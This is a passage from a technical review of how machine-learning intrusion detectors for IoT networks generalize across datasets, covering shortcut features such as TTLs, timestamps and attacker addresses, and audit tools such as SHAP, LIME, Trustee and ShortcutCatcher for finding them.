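The 94% for UDP floods is much less reliable. It comes from naive Bayes, which scored only 0.669 in cross-validation. Five other algorithms had perfect scores in cross-validation and on another session, but scored between 0.218 and 0.556 on the final test. Nobody choosing an algorithm from the earlier results would have picked naive Bayes. Three of the five scored exactly 0.218, the score a model gets when it gives every packet the same label and is right about 28% of the time.

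Kostas and colleagues found no outside recordings of host discovery, in which an attacker looks for active devices, so they couldn't test this attack, one of the five at 99%, on another dataset. Instead, they tested the Mirai model on the scanning tool's session and the scanning-tool model on Mirai's. This is harder than cross-validation because the two attacks used different devices and tools. But both sessions come from IoT-NID, so the result provides little evidence of how the models would perform on other networks.

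For password guessing, the training data had guesses against Telnet logins, while the final test had guesses against RTSP, a protocol for controlling video streams. The score of 0.738 therefore reflects a change of attack as well as a change of network. Data was also scarce for selecting features to detect ACK and HTTP floods, so Kostas and colleagues took validation traffic from the website of MazeBolt, a security company. They chose it because its floods closely resembled those in IoT-NID, but that resemblance makes the validation a less demanding test of the features.

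### What the final test could have missed

Kostas and colleagues examined the models with SHAP and found that they still used some shortcuts. The UDP-flood models relied partly on features that exist only in TCP packets. Every attack packet in that test used UDP, so any TCP packet had to be benign. Kostas and colleagues expect these features to matter much less on a network where most benign traffic is UDP. The port-scan model used an IP header flag with no obvious connection to scanning, and they attribute this to a coincidence in the training data.

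Shared tools are another possible explanation for good transfer. Laboratories tend to use the same few free programs, and several of the datasets discussed here involve Nmap. A program can leave an identifiable trace in every packet it sends. In the password-guessing data, the TCP window size separated the classes well, possibly because the guessing tool sets a fixed value. If two laboratories run the same tool with the same defaults, a model that learned such a value will pass a test across their datasets. The F1 scores for the floods and scans in *IoTGeM* can't rule this out, but a test on the same attacks run with a different tool could.

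The comparison with flow features favours *IoTGeM*, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Kostas and colleagues applied the same feature selection to flow features from CICFlowMeter. On the final test, the best flow model scored 0.115 for ACK floods, 0.500 for SYN floods and 0.001 for UDP floods. It scored 0.971 for HTTP floods and more than 0.99 for port scans, about the same as with window features. For ARP spoofing, flow features did better than window features, scoring 0.759 against 0.567.

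Kostas and colleagues blame the failures on features that measure the gaps between packets, because these depend heavily on the network. The UDP-flood model relied almost entirely on the shortest gap in each flow. However, the flow models also used source and destination ports, which Kostas and colleagues had removed as raw values from their own features. The scores are also not directly comparable, because theirs are calculated over packets and those of the flow models over connections. All eight flow models had an F1 score of 0.001 on UDP floods, probably because nearly every connection in the test belonged to the flood and the models labelled them all benign. The models failed completely on this test, but the score reflects the class mix as much as the features.

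### Other datasets, other results

Shared tools also help explain why transfer varies so much between attacks. In *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both of which contain office or enterprise traffic. The 2018 dataset has two recordings of some attacks, so the table gives two scores for those attacks.

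| Attack | Best F1 within 2017 data (%) | Best F1 on 2018 data (%) | Attack tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 99.6 | 100 | Same tool |
| Botnet | 98.2 | 98.4 | One shared tool, one new |
| Distributed denial of service | 99.9 | 96.8 and 99.9 | Same tool; partly new tools |
| Denial of service on web servers | 99.8 | 84.9 | Same four tools |
| Web attacks | 98.8 | 43.4 and 38.1 | Undocumented for 2018 |
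| Infiltration | 91.2 | 17.5 and 43.2 | Partly different |
| All attacks together | 99.8 | 72.0 | |

Detection mostly transferred for attacks made with the same tools, though the web-server attacks show that sharing tools isn't always enough. Detection of infiltration didn't transfer. The perfect score for password guessing may also be partly due to the destination port, which was among the five most predictive features in the 2017 data. The best model seems to have kept all five. Logins use the same ports in both datasets, so testing on a different network wouldn't reveal that shortcut.

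These are the best results from 12 algorithms with many settings, judged on the new dataset itself. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) reports worse results with the same two datasets and a corrected version of each. In 1,728 experiments, the models were nearly perfect when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but mostly no better than chance on the others, apart from a few combinations of attack and dataset. In another 2023 paper, *Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models*, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 instead and also argue that strong results on current datasets don't usually generalize.

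Testing on another dataset isn't always harder than holding out campaigns within one dataset, though. A random forest that Campos trained on CIC-IDS2017 had an F1 of 0.776 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, while the best result with campaigns held out within the 2018 data was 0.767. The older dataset contains earlier runs of similar attacks, and holding out a campaign removes such runs from the training data. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the random forest had an F1 of only 0.459.

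The choice of training and test datasets mattered even more in two studies of IoT data that Cantone and colleagues review. Popoola and colleagues' model, trained on ToN_IoT, had an F1 of 94.9% on that dataset, 79.0% on UNSW-NB15 and 29.2% on Bot-IoT. Sarhan and colleagues got an F1 of 87.9% when they trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on Bot-IoT, but 9.4% the other way round. The proportion of attacks in each dataset may explain much of this gap. Bot-IoT consists almost entirely of attacks, so a detector that flags nearly all traffic has a high F1 there and a very low one on a mostly benign dataset.

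The same check is useful for the industrial IoT detectors in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, the 2026 study in which a coarse port range became the shortcut. Four small models had an F1 of 0.97 on the dataset they were trained on, Edge-IIoTset. On Gotham, a dataset with 104 devices, they scored 0.18 to 0.28, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed, 0.09 to 0.13. Attacks make up 7.3% of the WUSTL test data, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of

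$$\frac{2 \times 0.073}{1 + 0.073} \approx 0.136.$$

None of the four models beat that. The decision tree came closest because it flagged nearly everything, which gave it a recall of 0.976 and a precision of 0.072. The same tree scored 0.530 on a test sample with a larger share of attacks, and WUSTL then looked like the easier of the two networks.

### Failures that aren't shortcuts

A low score on another dataset can also result from a mismatch in features. Datasets rarely have the same features, so researchers have to train on the ones they share. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure* used 16 values derived from ports, protocol and TCP flags, but WUSTL doesn't record the flags, so all four flag values were zero there. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest trained on one of UNSW-NB15 and ToN_IoT and tested on the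 other had an accuracy of 38 to 40%, but the two datasets had only seven features in common.

Inconsistent column names can complicate tests across datasets. The preprint on evaluation protocols also tested transfer from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of flooding attacks produced by the same institute with the same feature-extraction software. Matching the columns by name gave 24 shared features, and reconciling the spellings raised the number to 45.

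A detector can also fail because its threshold is in the wrong place, even if it has learned something useful. On both recordings in CIC-DDoS2019, the random forest from *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* classified almost everything as benign and did slightly worse than chance. On one recording, its scores still ranked attacks above benign flows fairly well. Adjusting the scores using labels for the first 1% of that recording raised macro-F1 from at most 0.05 to 0.85 without retraining the model. On the other recording, the ranking was poor, and adjustment with up to 10% of the flows didn't help much. A packet-rate threshold that suits quiet sensors but not cameras would be an example of a misplaced threshold, while relying on a port range that attackers no longer use would lead to a poor ranking.

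### Does a detector have to work on other networks?

Researchers disagree about how many of these tests a detector should have to pass. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) that evaluations should follow chronological order and that tests across varied networks should be mandatory. *A transfer-aware, deployment-oriented evaluation framework for NetFlow-based intrusion detection systems (TAN-IDS)* (2026) calls behaviour across networks a "first-class requirement" for research aimed at practical use. Requiring tests across networks is reasonable for a product shipped to thousands of homes, since nobody will record labelled attacks in each one.

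A factory operator who trains a detector for the factory's own machines could object that its performance on other networks doesn't matter. The factory's benign traffic has its own peculiarities, and learning them is useful as long as they last. On this view, the detector only has to keep working on one network over time.

*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) probably has the published method closest to this view. It uses benign traffic from one network in both training and testing, and adds attacks from other networks. This treats normal behaviour as specific to one network and attacks as something that can come from anywhere. Transfer still can't be ignored, because the paper also reports that its detectors missed most of the attacks from other networks. There were exceptions. For example, a detector trained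 on ToN_IoT, which has no botnet class, had an F1 of 82% on botnet attacks from other datasets.

*On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) objects that this isn't a test on a new network, because the benign traffic never changes. This matters for the 82% because imported attacks differ from local benign traffic in many ways unrelated to the attack, such as TTLs, window sizes and delays, and a model may flag them for those differences alone. One way to check would be to run the model on benign traffic from the network where the attacks were recorded. If it flags that traffic too, it has learned to recognise where traffic came from.

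The factory can't avoid transfer entirely either, because it has plenty of benign traffic but few or no labelled attacks. A classifier has to learn from attacks recorded elsewhere or staged at the factory, and staged attacks bring back the problems of the testbed. A detector trained only on benign traffic, like *Kitsune*, doesn't need labelled attacks, but it still has to distinguish an attack from a new camera or a firmware update.

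Retraining on local data can help, but not dependably. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure*, retraining the decision tree with 14,805 labelled examples from Gotham raised its F1 there from 0.170 to 0.638. A small recurrent network reached 0.585 with 2,961 examples but fell to 0.429 with more, and a convolutional network didn't improve. Obtaining 14,805 labelled examples would also be difficult for someone with a home router.

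Showing that a detector works across networks requires tests on several target networks, each with its own benign traffic, attacks made with tools not used for the training data, and a realistic proportion of attack traffic. Showing that it works on one network requires tests on months of that network's traffic recorded after training ends. This traffic must include new devices, software updates, fresh runs of known attacks and some attacks that were absent from training. Public recordings that last only hours or days are poor evidence that a detector will keep working on one network.

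## What remains when shortcut features are removed

Retraining a model without a suspicious feature is easier than recording months of new traffic, and it shows how much the model relied on that feature when all the others were available. Roy and Minu did this systematically in their September 2026 study of CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset that Martínez and colleagues recorded in Burgos. The dataset contains 3.6 million flows from 126 packet captures. About 849,000 of the flows come from captures of only benign traffic, and another two million are benign flows from captures that also contain an attack.

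### An address that is part of the label

Roy and Minu checked the data for values that could reveal the label. Besides the separate attack periods described earlier, they found that 99.5% of attack flows outside the man-in-the-middle class came from one address.

This is almost inevitable because the labelling rule required every attack flow, except in ARP spoofing, to have the attacker's address at one end. Martínez and colleagues checked all 680,865 flows labelled this way and found no exceptions. In the remaining 0.5%, the attacker's machine was presumably the recipient.

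### Four models and four sets of features

Roy and Minu compared LightGBM (a boosted-tree program), a random forest, a neural network with several layers and a linear classifier. They held out whole captures for testing and ran each experiment with three random seeds. LightGBM's average scores were:

| Features | Macro-F1 (%) | Attack recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except timestamps (75 features) | 88.36 | 80.60 |
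| The same, without host identifiers such as addresses | 88.07 | 79.65 |
| Flow behaviour only | 92.58 | 89.25 |
| Flow behaviour plus six timestamps | 99.28 | 99.86 |

Roy and Minu also removed the ports and the application fields, leaving only flow behaviour: packet and byte counts, packet sizes, durations, gaps between packets and TCP flags. NFStream, the program that assembled the flows, produces the application fields by inspecting up to 20 packets of each flow and recording details such as the application it recognises and the name of the requested server.

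Removing the host identifiers lowered macro-F1 by only 0.3 points, even though the attacker's address is built into most of the labels. A shortcut may add little to the overall score if other features already distinguish the same flows.

Removing the ports and application fields raised macro-F1 by 4.5 points. Extra features can hurt performance when a model is tested on other captures, because it may learn port numbers or server names that mark attacks only in its training captures. The detectors in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* similarly depended on port ranges.

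The 4.5-point gain is uncertain, though. On flow behaviour alone, LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network scored 92.58%, 92.59% and 92.55%, each with a standard deviation of 8.18 points. Any three runs with that average and spread must include one at or below 87.9% and one at or above 97.3%. Since three different models had the same spread, most of it probably comes from which captures were in the test set. The standard error of each average is about 4.7 points, slightly more than the gain. The gain would be more convincing if behaviour alone did better on the same captures in all three runs, but we can't tell that from the averages.

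The gain from timestamps is easier to trust. The three runs with timestamps averaged 99.28%, so none of them can have scored below 97.8%, and at least one run without timestamps scored about ten points below that minimum.

### Why timestamps didn't help every model

The linear model stayed at 90.62% because it can't isolate separate attack periods as a tree can. It could draw one boundary between the benign recordings at the start and the attack captures that followed, but 73% of the flows in those later captures are also benign, so the date alone does little to help a linear model identify attacks.

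The neural network did worse with timestamps, mainly because its recall on denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.89% to 72.52%. The standard deviation of the second figure is 47.57 points, which is so large that only one pattern fits. Two of the three runs must have caught almost every attack flow, and the third only about 18%:

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 17.6}{3} \approx 72.5.$$

The average combines one very poor run with two excellent ones. A plausible explanation is that the test captures in the poor run came from times when the training data contained mostly benign traffic, and the network gave the date more weight than the obvious signs of a flood. LightGBM and the random forest both stayed at 99.96%.

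The random forest also benefited less from timestamps than LightGBM did. With them, it caught 47.59% of ARP-spoofing flows, while LightGBM caught 99.50%. The study's abstract reports 99.28% for "tree-based models", but a random forest that missed about half the flows of a common attack probably didn't score that high.

### Recall by attack

The overall scores hide large differences between attacks. The next table gives recall on flow behaviour alone, with whole captures held out.

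| Attack | Flows in dataset | LightGBM (%) | Random forest (%) | Neural network (%) | Linear model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 593,576 | 99.94 | 99.96 | 99.89 | 94.01 |
| ARP spoofing | 61,042 | 35.66 | 35.66 | 35.52 | 35.48 |
| Scanning | 51,155 | 99.92 | 99.96 | 99.83 | 91.91 |
| SQL injection | 33,814 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.77 |
| DNS beaconing | 1,611 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
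| MQTT injection | 486 | 88.56 | 88.84 | 86.47 | 45.90 |
| Brute force | 223 | 92.75 | 98.41 | 66.03 | 28.82 |

The study's most encouraging result is that floods, scans and SQL injection are easy to detect in this dataset without addresses, ports or dates, even in captures the models hadn't seen.

Roy and Minu call the patterns behind these results genuine and invariant, but the experiment can't establish that they are invariant. Martínez and colleagues kept the network, the devices' roles and the addresses the same in every session, and generally used one program per type of attack: Nmap for scans, sqlmap for SQL injection, Hydra for password guessing and hping3 for the ICMP and SYN floods. hping3's SYN packets are normally 40 bytes long because they lack the TCP options that ordinary operating systems include, whereas the thermostat's SYN in the opening example was 60 bytes. A model could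 detect the flood from that difference, which would still count as flow behaviour.

Roy and Minu also conclude from the three models' nearly identical macro-F1 scores that the features limit detection more than the choice of model does. This holds for the common attacks, but the random forest caught 98% of the brute-force password guesses and the neural network only 66%. The difference hardly affects macro-F1 because brute force makes up 0.03% of attack flows. The detection rates are rough because the whole dataset has only 223 brute-force flows, which is also why LightGBM's 92.75% has a standard deviation of almost nine points.

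### The 35.6% ceiling for ARP spoofing

All four models found between 35.5% and 35.7% of the ARP-spoofing flows. Roy and Minu explain that the attacker only forwards traffic between two devices, so the flows look much like normal communication.

The labels may be just as much of a problem, since for this attack they were based on time alone. They would therefore also cover connections between devices that the attacker didn't touch. If 60% of the flows in the interval were unaffected, a perfect detector would have a recall of 40%. LightGBM's 99.50% recall with timestamps would then include thousands of harmless flows that the model flagged because of when they occurred.

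Even the linear model reached the ceiling, so the detectable third of the flows must differ clearly from benign traffic, while the rest barely differ. One possible reason is that a relayed packet crosses the switch twice, on its way to the attacker and again on its way to the victim. The monitoring computer may have recorded both copies, which would double the packet count of affected flows.

The packet captures could settle this, because a relayed packet carries the attacker's hardware address for part of its journey. Someone could use that address to relabel only the flows that passed through the attacker's machine. Martínez and colleagues published the captures partly to allow such relabelling.

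The flow table probably omits the most direct evidence of ARP spoofing. The forged messages have no ports and aren't part of any IP connection, so a program that groups IP packets by address and port leaves them out. Existing detection tools track which hardware address belongs to which IP address and raise an alarm when the pairing changes. A model given raw hardware addresses can memorise the attacker's machine, but a feature that records changes in the pairing would work against any attacker. Removing all hardware address information would prevent the memorising but also discard the evidence of changed pairings.

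### Did the address give the DNS beacons away?

With all features except timestamps, LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.78% of the DNS beacons. With only behavioural features, they detected none. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address, 192.168.8.120, and could not detect the beacons without it.

The address can't be the whole explanation. Every beacon flow has it at one end, so a model that treated the address alone as a sign of attack would have caught all the beacons, but these models missed almost three quarters of them. Perhaps they used the address only in combination with something else.

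The comparison also removes several features at once, since behaviour alone leaves out the ports and application fields as well as the address. The study's abstract more cautiously attributes the result to the loss of "contextual features". One of NFStream's application fields is the requested server name, which for a DNS query can be the name the device is looking up. If the beacons repeatedly looked up the same unusual name, that field could have exposed them. Roy and Minu trained a model with ports and application fields but no addresses, and its recall on the beacons would help to separate these explanations.

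Even the 27.78% is less precise than it looks, with a standard deviation of 4.81 points. The mean and standard deviation are exactly what would result if the three runs had detected a quarter, a quarter and a third of the beacons. Other combinations are possible, but such simple fractions may mean that the test sets contained very few beacons, or many copies of a few.

The models were using some context from this particular laboratory. Behaviour couldn't replace it, because each beacon looks like an ordinary DNS lookup and Roy and Minu counted 1,070,736 benign flows alongside the 1,611 beacons, about 665 for each.

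### What random splitting changed

Roy and Minu repeated the LightGBM experiments with a random split.

| Features | Macro-F1, captures held out (%) | Macro-F1, random split (%) | Recall, captures held out (%) | Recall, random split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except timestamps | 88.36 | 87.99 | 80.60 | 93.49 |
| Without host identifiers | 88.07 | 88.00 | 79.65 | 93.65 |
| Flow behaviour only | 92.58 | 88.65 | 89.25 | 94.45 |
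| Behaviour plus timestamps | 99.28 | 99.57 | 99.86 | 99.42 |

Random splitting raised attack recall by up to 14 points, but it raised macro-F1 only when timestamps were included, and then by just 0.29 points. With behavioural features alone, macro-F1 fell by almost four points. These results only partly support the paper's claim that random splitting substantially inflates performance.

Part of the rise in recall has a simpler cause than leakage. A random split gives the test set the same mix of attacks as the whole dataset, but a split by capture may not. Applying LightGBM's recall for each attack, measured with captures held out, to the numbers of flows in the whole dataset gives

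$$\frac{593{,}576 \times 0.9994 + 61{,}042 \times 0.3566 + \dots + 223 \times 0.9275}{741{,}907} \approx 0.944.$$

The random split gave almost the same result, 94.45%, so the five-point rise in recall on flow behaviour can be explained without leakage. The held-out captures probably contained a larger share of ARP spoofing, about one attack flow in six, compared with one in twelve in the whole dataset.

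The mix can't easily explain all of the larger increases, 13 and 14 points, that appear when ports and application fields are included. If it again accounts for about five points, eight or nine remain. Those may come from real leakage, since a port number or server name learned from a training capture also helps classify the other flows from that capture.

Macro-F1 didn't rise with recall because there were too many false alarms. Using behavioural features alone, precision was 86.78% with captures held out and 73.44% with the random split. The random split had about 388 benign flows for every 100 attack flows. LightGBM caught about 94 of the attacks and flagged 34 of the benign flows, a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Precision may be lower in the random split partly because the benign flows that trigger false alarms are concentrated in a few captures. A random split always includes its share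 of them, whereas a test on held-out captures may include many or hardly any, which would also help explain the eight-point spread between runs.

The published scores for the random split imply a false-positive rate of about 9% with addresses, ports and application fields included, and 0.2% with behaviour and timestamps. LightGBM therefore raised most of its false alarms on benign flows that it could distinguish from attacks by date but not by behaviour or address. Some of these flows might be attack packets that fell just outside the recorded interval and so were labelled benign. Checking a few hundred of them in the packet captures would show whether the detector or the labels were wrong.

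### Evidence spread over several flows

For attacks such as DNS beaconing, Roy and Minu suggest combining information from many flows, for example by measuring how varied a device's DNS queries are or by mapping which machines contact each other. They didn't test this, partly because the dataset has so few beacons.

For each flow in the *Kitsune* data, Vela and Pellicer counted the flows, different destination machines and different destination ports in the same source's traffic over the past 60 seconds. Adding these three counts raised the macro-F1 of their boosted-tree model from 0.394 to 0.932 on a seven-class task. The counts use only past and simultaneous traffic, so a working detector could compute them too. The drawback is that they take time to build up. In a check with eight alerts from one source to eight different ports, the port count was 1 at the first alert and reached 8 only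 at the last.

Some of that improvement may not reflect better detection. Vela and Pellicer split the data randomly, and neighbouring flows from one source have almost the same counts. The counts could also help a model identify the recording by its typical traffic volume, as the timestamp did before Vela and Pellicer removed it. A test on separate recordings of the same attacks would show how much of the improvement remains.

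These counts would probably do little to detect DNS beacons. An infected device that sends one query every five minutes to the usual DNS server has a count of one for flows, machines and ports in almost every 60-second window, just like a healthy device that looks up an address now and then. A detector would need to follow each device for hours and measure how regular its queries are. Even then, a thermostat that looks up its manufacturer's server every five minutes would appear much the same, so the detector would also need a record of the names the device normally looks up.

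## Finding and preventing shortcuts

Researchers can remove a shortcut feature only if they suspect it. Addresses and timestamps are more obvious candidates than TCP window sizes or checksums, and researchers have developed several procedures for finding the less obvious features or making them useless to a model.

### Features that work for every attack

One-rule baselines, like those of D'hooge and colleagues, find features that separate attacks from benign traffic, but legitimate features do that too. *Discovering Non-Metadata Contaminant Features in Intrusion Detection Datasets* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding a more specific warning sign in features other than addresses, ports and times. The method needs a dataset with several labelled attack classes. It trains a model on one class and tests it on all the others, which the paper calls blind generalisation.

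In this invented example, two single-feature models are trained to detect a SYN flood, then tested on two attacks that were not in the training data. The figures are balanced accuracies, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Only feature | SYN flood | Password guessing | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-open connections | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| TTL | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

An unusually large number of half-open connections is evidence of a flood but not of SQL injection, so a rule based on them should fail on the other attacks. The TTL rule works on all three attacks, most likely because the same machine launched them.

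D'hooge and colleagues audited six widely used datasets. In each one, several features gave nearly identical scores on every attack class, whichever class the model had trained on. Some of these features alone gave a balanced accuracy above 90%.

The audit misses shortcuts that belong to a single attack. A rule for 542-byte flood packets would fail on password guessing, so it would look as specific to the flood as a rule for half-open connections. Even a timestamp can pass the audit, although a tree that learns the flood ran from minute 30 to minute 40 will miss an attack at minute 60.

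The audit can also flag a legitimate feature. If every attack in a dataset is a flood, a high packet rate should carry over from one attack class to the next. Failing the audit therefore doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, and someone still has to look at the packets.

### What a SHAP value measures

SHAP, the tool that exposed the timestamp in Vela and Pellicer's model, takes a trained model, one example and a set of background examples. It returns a number for each feature, and these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output for the background examples.

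Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep the example's values and all others take values from the background. With $n$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins the known features, over every order in which they could join.

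Suppose a detector gives a flow an alarm score of 0.95, and its average score on the background data is 0.20. Knowing only the packet size raises the score to 0.70, and knowing only the TCP window raises it to 0.50. Packet size then adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.475. The window's SHAP value is 0.275, and the two add up to 0.75, the difference between the flow's score and the background average.

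The calculation measures how much the model relies on each feature, so a shortcut and a legitimate feature can get the same value. Vela and Pellicer recognised the timestamp as a problem because they knew what it was. A high importance value for the TCP window would have been harder to interpret. Importance can also be split between near-duplicate features, such as byte counts with and without headers, which makes each look less important than the information they both carry.

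### Explanations based on impossible packets

When an explanation method replaces features with values from background data, it can create an impossible packet, such as a UDP packet with a SYN flag. The model still gives an output for that packet, and the method uses that output in the explanation. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) call this domain blindness in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*.

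Two toy detectors show why it matters. An output of 1 means "attack".

| Packet | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, no SYN | 0 | 0 |
| TCP, SYN | 1 | 1 |
| UDP, no SYN | 0 | 0 |
| UDP, SYN (impossible) | 1 | 0 |

If detector A raises an alarm for every packet with a SYN flag, and detector B only for TCP packets with a SYN flag, they agree on every packet that can occur, because UDP has no SYN flag. Their SHAP values still differ. When SHAP is used to explain the alarm for a TCP packet with a SYN flag, with a UDP packet as the background, the SYN flag gets 1 and the protocol gets 0 for detector A, while each gets 0.5 for detector B. The whole difference arises because SHAP also runs the detectors on an impossible packet, UDP with a SYN flag, and only detector A raises an alarm for it.

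El-Mahmoud and colleagues write down rules that real traffic obeys. For example, durations are never negative, a mean lies between the minimum and the maximum, and TCP flags are zero outside TCP. They prove that an explanation tool that only uses inputs obeying these rules gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all such inputs. In the toy example, clearing the SYN flag on the UDP packet gives both detectors the same explanation, 0.5 and 0.5.

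Researchers built protocol-aware versions of four explanation tools and tested them with three types of model on four datasets, mostly of office or enterprise traffic. One tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of an example, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. In six of 12 comparisons, standard LIME listed the same top features on every run. In those six cases, the protocol-aware version's lists had an average overlap of 0.575 between runs, where overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of five features, that would mean three or four in common.

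Perfect repeatability is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. But the lower overlap doesn't show that the new version is more accurate. That version changed both how LIME draws its copies and how it repairs them, so the drop in overlap may have little to do with impossible packets.

Another test replaced the top features with their average values and checked whether the model's output changed as the explanation implied. For neural networks, the average correlation fell from 0.28 with standard LIME to −0.07 with the protocol-aware version. But this test can also violate protocol rules, for example by assigning an average SYN count to a UDP flow, which has no SYN packets.

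The choice of explanation tool also affects which features appear important. When LIME and SHAP ranked the features of the same neural network on NSL-KDD, the rankings had a correlation of −0.137, slightly below the zero expected for unrelated lists.

Protocol rules alone can't identify a shortcut, because an attacker's TTL of 64 is valid, and so is a flood in which every packet has 542 bytes. The repairs apply to LIME and to KernelSHAP, the general version of SHAP, but not to TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees.

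### Copying a model with a small tree

LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, instead approximate the whole model with a decision tree that a person can read. Their program, Trustee, takes a trained model and a dataset, usually the training data. It works as follows, with the settings they suggest as a starting point:

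1. Trustee runs the model on the data and records its answers, right or wrong.
2. It draws a random 30% of the data and trains a tree on part of that sample to reproduce the answers. Wherever the tree and the model disagree on the rest, it adds those examples to the data again. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that matches the model best.
3. It cuts this tree down to the ten branches that cover the most examples.
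4. It repeats the procedure ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the traffic to check what they had inferred from each tree. Only the last of these four models is for IoT traffic.

| Model | What the tree used | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that recognises VPN (encrypted tunnel) traffic | Three bytes near the start | F1 unchanged at 0.955 after altering those bytes, but 0.398 after altering the first 128 |
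| Random forest on CIC-IDS2017, Heartbleed attack | Largest packet from the server | F1 of 0 on 1,000 new attacks |
| nPrintML on CIC-IDS2017, which reads packet headers bit by bit | TTL | F1 of 0 for denial of service and 0.13 for port scans on a university network |
| *Kitsune* on Mirai | Packet counts over 1.5 seconds and one minute | Attack scores fell to benign levels when the attack slowed down |

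The VPN model's shortcut came from how the traffic was recorded. The tree needed only three comparisons to match every answer the neural network gave on the test data. The recordings of ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, while about 90% of the VPN recordings didn't, so the same byte position held different fields. One of the three bytes the tree checked was the protocol number in VPN traffic and part of a machine's hardware address in ordinary traffic.

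The tree still did not fully describe the network. Altering the three bytes the tree used made no difference because the network used other information in the headers. A tree can match a model's predictions on one dataset without using the same features.

Heartbleed is another example. In this attack, a server with a software flaw sends back data from its memory. The tree identified the attacks by server packets of more than about 12,000 bytes. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the next tree used the total time between the server's packets, which was long because the attacker had never closed the connection. This led them to run the same tool again, but close each connection after the leak. The forest missed all 1,000 attacks, even though the packets were as large as before and the first tree's rule should have caught them.

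Jacobs and colleagues also recommend removing the most important features one after another and retraining. If accuracy hardly changes, they treat this as a strong sign of spurious correlations. nPrintML started with 4,480 features and still had an F1 of 0.990 when only the TCP options were left. TCP options depend heavily on the operating system, so it is reasonable to suspect a spurious correlation here. The test is weaker as a general rule, because a real flood changes dozens of statistics at once and a model could lose one legitimate feature without getting worse.

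Someone who knows network protocols has to read the tree. A very small tree may be a sign of a shortcut or of an easy task. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that finding no problem doesn't prove that a model is trustworthy.

### Discarding features that fail in a second environment

*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with a second dataset. Suppose packet size separates attacks perfectly in one network and is useless in another, while classifying by half-open connections is correct 90% of the time in both. A model trained on the first network relies on packet size, so it is 100% accurate there and 50% accurate in the second. Trained without packet size, it would be 90% accurate in both.

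ShortcutCatcher needs a training set and a smaller labelled verification set that has the same features but comes from a different setting. It trains a model and lists the five most important features. Then it retrains the model without each of the five in turn and discards the feature whose removal most improves accuracy on the verification set. It repeats these steps and returns the version that performed best on the verification set. With 40 features, a complete run takes nearly 200 trial trainings, although the most harmful features are usually removed early.

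Zhao and colleagues tested the method on recognising services, apps and websites in encrypted traffic, not on attacks. The macro-F1 scores of a random forest, in percent, were:

| Task | Original environment | Changed environment, all features | Changed environment, after removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of service over a VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 Android apps, recorded a month apart | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
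| 25 Android apps, different versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The scores in the changed environment rose by half or more in every task but remained low. Removing a shortcut doesn't create better evidence. Zhao and colleagues think the lower scores realistically reflect how hard these tasks are.

The changed environment was partly artificial. They took later traffic from the same datasets, replaced the IP addresses, shifted the TCP timestamps and recalculated the checksums. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, because the changes target fields that people already suspect of being shortcuts.

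ShortcutCatcher found one shortcut that nobody had reported. The devices that recorded the Android traffic had left their network hardware to calculate TCP checksums, so the recordings contained the same checksum in every packet of a flow, and a model could use it to identify the flow. Recalculating the checksums removed this pattern, and ShortcutCatcher then discarded them.

For intrusion detection, the second environment would need its own labelled attacks and the same features as the first. Few pairs of public datasets meet these requirements, as D'hooge and colleagues noted in their work on destination ports. As with *IoTGeM*, the selection would not remove a trace left by an attack tool that both laboratories use. ShortcutCatcher also removes one feature at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of features.

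### Recording new traffic after each explanation

Researchers can record new traffic in which a feature alone no longer predicts the label, instead of discarding the feature. netUnicorn, a data-collection platform from 2023, supports a loop in which researchers train a model, use an explanation tool to find faults in the data, change the collection experiment and record again.

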